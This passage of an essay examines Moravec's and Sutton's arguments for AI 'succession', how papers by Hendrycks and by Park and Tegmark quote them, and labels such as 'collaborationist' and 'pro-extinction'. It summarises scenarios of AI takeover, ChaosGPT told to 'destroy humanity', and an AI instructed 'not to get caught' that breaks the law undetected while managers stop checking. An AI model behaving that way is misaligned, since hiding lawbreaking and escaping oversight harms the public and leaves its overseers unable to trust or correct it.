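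Between the two sentences in the synopsis, Moravec explains that the machines are our progeny. In the next paragraph, which begins with "But", he turns to our retirement. He observes that "Some biological children can be convinced to care for elderly parents" and proposes creating machines that would do the same for us.

Sutton gave his talk, *AI Succession*, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in 2023. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) cite a video of the talk and report Sutton as arguing that "succession to AI is inevitable", and that while "they could displace us from existence", "we should not resist succession". The second quotation is Moravec's phrase. The word "while" makes it a drawback that Sutton admits before giving his own opinion, but in the synopsis it leads to an explanation of why Moravec was not very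 alarmed.

The passage comes from a chapter on malicious use. Shortly before it, Hendrycks and his co-authors describe ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody instructed to "destroy humanity" and that got as far as compiling research on nuclear weapons and sending tweets. They then turn to people whose beliefs might lead them to let AIs displace humans, and name Larry Page, the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sutton. They separately discuss psychopaths and others who might want to cause harm, but include all these people under malicious use.

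Park and Tegmark (2023) quote the talk at greater length in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. Their extract begins "Rather quickly, they would displace us from existence" and skips to the sentence about bowing out. After another cut, Sutton says we should embrace succession and asks why we would want more intelligent beings "kept subservient to us".

Moravec wrote "could", but Park and Tegmark's quotation has "would", which removes his hedge. Hendrycks and his co-authors also have "could", so Park and Tegmark probably introduced the change, and it seems unlikely that either group copied from the other. Park and Tegmark's first cut also removes Moravec's reason for approving, which was that the machines are our children. They marked the cut, but readers cannot tell what it removed.

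It is harder to tell whether Sutton or the papers' authors left out Moravec's name. Some years before Shanghai, in *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton had shown an audience a graph of computing power labelled "figure by Hans Moravec, 1998". Since he credited the graph, he probably credited the borrowed paragraph too. If he did, the papers' authors left out the name, an easy mistake because listeners may not notice where a speaker stops quoting. If he did not, they had little reason to suspect that the words weren't his. Tegmark had discussed Moravec in *Life 3.0*, but the sentence he quoted there came from *Mind Children*.

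Sutton read the passage out with approval, so it is still good evidence of what he thinks, but leaving Moravec out weakens the paper's own argument. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the wish to hurry AI along without restrictions is "alarmingly common" among leading researchers and technology leaders, and they give three men as examples. Moravec would have been a fourth. Citing him would also have shown that a leading roboticist had published this view a quarter of a century earlier, so nobody could dismiss it as a product of the excitement over ChatGPT.

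The extract's worst effect comes from joining the two men's words, so that Sutton's question about subservience follows Moravec's advice to bow out as if one person held both views. In *Robot*, however, Moravec answers that question with his plan for a long human retirement. He had asked much the same question in 1986, when he was closer to Sutton's position. Someone who took the extract for a summary of Moravec's mature view would think he opposed the safeguards he had proposed.

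### "Collaborationist"

Park and Tegmark call Sutton an egregious example of a "collaborationist". The word recalls people who worked with an occupying army, but it also has a precise meaning in their mathematical model of a conflict over AI.

The model has two sides. A "pro-human movement" wants to restrict AI to helping people with their work, and an "AI replacement movement" wants no such limits. They fight a series of battles, and a side that has split into many parts brings less strength to each one. Against a strong enough opponent, the pro-human side does best if it unites completely. Uniting costs each member *c*. If the side wins, each member gains a benefit *b* in every later period, worth less the longer they must wait for it. With a discount rate *r*, these benefits add up to *b* ÷ (*e*^*r* − 1). If *q*₀ is the chance of winning while divided and *q*₁ the chance after uniting,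 a member gains by uniting when:

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *b* ÷ (*e*^*r* − 1) > *c*

Suppose that uniting raises the chance of victory from 20 to 50 percent. A member who values victory at 100 in total should then be willing to give up as much as 30 to unite. A short-sighted member has a high *r*, so she values victory less and will give up less. A collaborationist has a negative *b* because he believes he will personally do better if the other side wins. This makes the left-hand side negative, so he will not join even if he has to give up nothing.

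Moravec's sentences are poor evidence of this attitude. He says that machines could displace us from existence and that we should bow out. He is recommending a sacrifice for heirs he is proud of, and does not expect to profit from it. The model could include this motive if *b* covered what a person wants for others, but Park and Tegmark define collaborationism by personal benefit. Their definition fits their other example much better, the AI specialists who earn up to $900,000 a year by automating other people's jobs.

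The motive affects what might change such a person's mind. Park and Tegmark want to convince people who do not yet feel threatened that AI endangers their interests too. That argument would not persuade Moravec, who predicted the end of his own species. Park and Tegmark also suggest moral criticism, and complain that Sutton received a partnership with an AI company "instead of being shunned". Shunning might discourage others from saying such things in public, but it would not show them what is wrong with the idea that the machines are our children.

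### What Sutton's successors would inherit

The slides with Moravec's graph very probably come from the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico where Tegmark heard Sutton speak. Sutton put the chance of human-level AI at 25 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2040, with a 10 percent chance that nobody would ever create it. Moravec had also expected humanlike reasoning by about 2040.

Moravec and Sutton disagreed about servitude. In his slides, Sutton defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not forced to continue. He argued that slavery is wrong and also fails in the long run, so that "super-intelligent slaves" would become "super-intelligent adversaries". Moravec could have replied that his robots would not be slaves by this definition, since they would want to serve. That reply works only if people can choose what a machine wants. Moravec no longer believes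 they can do this precisely with neural networks, so Sutton's warning is now harder for him to answer.

Sutton wanted people to share power with the machines. He told people to lose their "sense of entitlement" and include AIs in their "circle of empathy", and he called for social, legal, political and cultural arrangements to make sure things turned out well. The slides do not describe these arrangements, whereas Moravec described his in detail, including who would collect the taxes and a ban on robot voting.

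At a Toronto conference in 2023, Sutton explained how humans and machines might share a society. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so AIs need not share all our goals. He suggested that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, but did not extend this to systems such as self-driving cars. Critics who quote only the Shanghai talk leave out this exception.

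Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who spoke at the same session, said that history offered "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed. If they meant different species, the claim is hard to reconcile with the extinction of the dodo, which people caused partly by bringing other animals to its island. Moravec's example of the marsupials also shows that a superior species can wipe out another without intending any harm.

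The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Richard Sutton at length in 2025. Sutton mentioned Moravec only in connection with "Moravec's paradox", the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Patel had just remarked that AI systems can solve difficult mathematical problems but cannot keep learning as every mammal can throughout its life.

Sutton's views on learning make his successors a different kind of heir from Moravec's. He thinks language models merely mimic people and expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those models. A digital mind could learn about the world once and copy its knowledge to others, which Sutton thinks will matter much more than "trying to learn from people". He bases this partly on the history of AI, in which methods that relied on human knowledge repeatedly lost to methods that relied on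 computation and experience.

If Sutton is right, the most capable machines may owe little to human culture. If a machine had taught itself everything, we could not call it our child on the ground that we had raised it. It might still find human books interesting, as a historian does Roman letters, but that would not make it our heir in the sense that Moravec needed. The language models that Sutton considers a dead end are better described as mind children than the machines he hopes will replace them.

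Sutton relies more on the fact that we design the machines. He told Patel that the universe had passed through four great stages: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things were now producing designed beings. Plants, animals and people can reproduce without understanding how they work, but people would understand the intelligence they designed and could therefore improve it. This is a reason for engineers to feel proud, but it doesn't show that the latest stage is the best, since a star may also end as a black hole. Patel pointed out that the researchers who train today's neural networks do not fully understand them.

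Sutton said that it was "our choice" whether to celebrate the machines as our offspring or to say that they are not us and be horrified. Moravec had also made the question sound open in 1993, when he wrote that "depending on your point of view" humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. But both of Moravec's options were flattering, and Sutton was more candid in allowing for horror. In doing so, he also gave up Moravec's best reason for approving of the machines, because if we are free to choose how to see them, someone who chooses horror has not made a mistake.

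### The best case for succession

Sutton gave Patel a four-part argument that succession is inevitable. First, no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Patel accepted all four.

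The first part of Sutton's argument is the easiest to question, because people can agree to forbid one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Many governments that were bitterly opposed on almost everything else signed the treaty banning biological weapons, though the Soviet Union then secretly broke it. The last part also needs more support than Sutton gave it, since the cleverest people do not usually end up in charge. Superintelligent machines might be so far ahead of people that the comparison would not apply, but that has to be argued. Sutton had also been less certain earlier that human-level AI would arrive. His slides said it was not inevitable, because we might destroy ourselves first, and put the chance of its arrival at about 90 percent.

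Even a sound argument of this kind would not settle whether succession is welcome, and Sutton conceded that succession could turn out well or badly. His better argument is about control. People have never been able to decide what their descendants will value, and every generation finds some of its grandchildren's opinions strange. Anyone who insists on one particular future will come into conflict with people who want a different one. If machines can think and have purposes of their own, keeping them in service forever would be unjust as well as dangerous. The decent policy is to pursue our own local goals, give up the idea that we are entitled to rule because we were here first, and try to get along.

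This case is stronger than Moravec's in one respect, because it does not require anyone to believe that culture is most of what a person is or that the human line continues in a machine. Someone who considers the machines complete strangers could still accept that enslaving them would be wrong.

Sutton's argument about slavery concerns how to treat such machines once they exist, and it gives us no reason to build them. A couple can believe that children should grow up free without being obliged to have any. Someone could accept Sutton's whole argument and still conclude that people should avoid creating minds they would have to either enslave or obey.

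Patel replied mainly to the comparison with children. He said that calling the machines part of humanity gives little reassurance, because the Nazis were human too, and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton answered that he thought the present state of the world was "pretty bad", so he was open to change. Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution had also been a change, and that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have been wise to ask what would replace him. Patel wanted to give AI sound values, as parents try to give their children sound values without planning their careers.

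Sutton asked whether there were values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but he said this does not stop parents from teaching honesty or raising children who refuse to do harm. Sutton accepted much of this and added that any change ought to be voluntary. It is hard to see how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable. Moravec's assurance to Platt that nobody would have to buy a robot raises the same problem.

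A more worrying reply is that good values might not last even if people managed to instil them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how competition might remove them. In its scenario, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The two systems behave identically most of the time, but the second tends to do better because it can break the law when it could gain by doing so unnoticed. Other companies then copy it. As months pass without obvious mistakes, managers stop checking what the systems do. Later the AIs begin to develop their own replacements, and the original designers' intentions matter less and less as the systems go through what may be many generations in the time it takes to raise one human child.

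Moravec expected this kind of selection among the Exes. Hendrycks describes it happening in ordinary companies on Earth, where Moravec thought built-in laws would hold it back. Moravec's police clauses would make the other companies punish an outlaw, but those companies would miss a system that breaks the law only when nobody will notice. An optimist could answer that the other companies' machines would be just as clever and might notice what humans could not, but this answer fails if all the machines have learned to break the law undetected.

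Hendrycks's remedies nevertheless resemble Moravec's. Both propose designing AIs' motives carefully, limiting what AIs may do and building institutions that encourage them to cooperate. But Hendrycks wants to stop humanity from losing control of its future, while Moravec wanted only to postpone that loss until people had enjoyed their retirement. Critics who treat Moravec simply as an opponent of safety overlook one of the earliest detailed versions of the kind of policy they favour.

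Sutton gave another reason for doubt in the same interview. He imagined an AI sending out copies of itself to study different subjects, then taking what they had learned back into its own mind. The returning knowledge might contain viruses or "hidden goals", he said, and "you can lose your mind this way". He was describing a danger to the AIs themselves. But if their minds are so easy to corrupt, people could not count on the effects of a good upbringing to last, and neither Sutton nor Moravec might want to celebrate the successors that eventually inherited the universe.

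Sutton's *The future of AI*, the abstract of a lecture at the University of California, Los Angeles, rejects central control "based on fear/safety" in favour of decentralised cooperation, and recommends embracing AI with courage and pride. Decentralisation would make it harder for one tyrant or one faulty machine to take over, but it would also leave in place the competition that Hendrycks fears, unless the independent parties could agree on rules and enforce them. Moravec's police clauses were an attempt both to prevent such a takeover and to restrain competition.

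### Is Moravec "pro-extinction"?

Writers have several names for people who hold such views, including "Cheerful Apocalyptics", which comes from a *Wall Street Journal* essay summarised in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. The essay discusses Page and Sutton and describes their position as niche but with some influential believers, a lower estimate of its popularity than "alarmingly common". The name would suit Moravec, who told Platt not to worry, though he would have objected to "apocalyptic".

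"Successionist" is a more neutral term. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes milder successionists, who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, from people with more extreme views. Its example of the more extreme views is Way of the Future, an attempt to found a religion to worship an AI as a god. It adds that even the milder view leaves humanity open to replacement.

Moravec mostly belongs with the milder group because of his universal pension. But he reassured Platt that the machines' eventual takeover would be "swift and painless", and an opponent of human destruction would normally object to even a painless takeover. He also does not fit neatly on either side of Torres's division, since he expected both uploading and replacement by robots.

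"Pro-extinction" is the harshest of the names. Moravec had told Platt that succession would not be extinction, but people do not get to decide what the consequences of their proposals are called. If he was wrong to think that a machine could carry on what matters in humanity, then he was recommending extinction without realizing it.

Suppose an engineer wants to build a dam that will flood a village. She plans to move the villagers to new houses uphill and thinks the village will survive there. The villagers think it will die with the old streets and the churchyard. They may be right, and they can fairly say that she supports a project that will destroy their village. But someone who had heard only that she was "in favour of destroying villages" would imagine a very different woman, because they would not know about the new houses.

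The engineer's case is better than Moravec's in one respect, because she moves the villagers themselves, whereas in his forecast machines that had never been human would replace most people. This difference makes his claim of survival harder to believe and critics' use of the word "extinction" more reasonable, but it does not show that extinction was his aim.

A critic can add a sentence saying that Moravec welcomed a future without biological humans, that he thought humanity would live on in the machines, and that she thinks he was wrong. Readers would then know why the word "extinction" is in dispute and could decide for themselves whether the machines would be a continuation of humanity.
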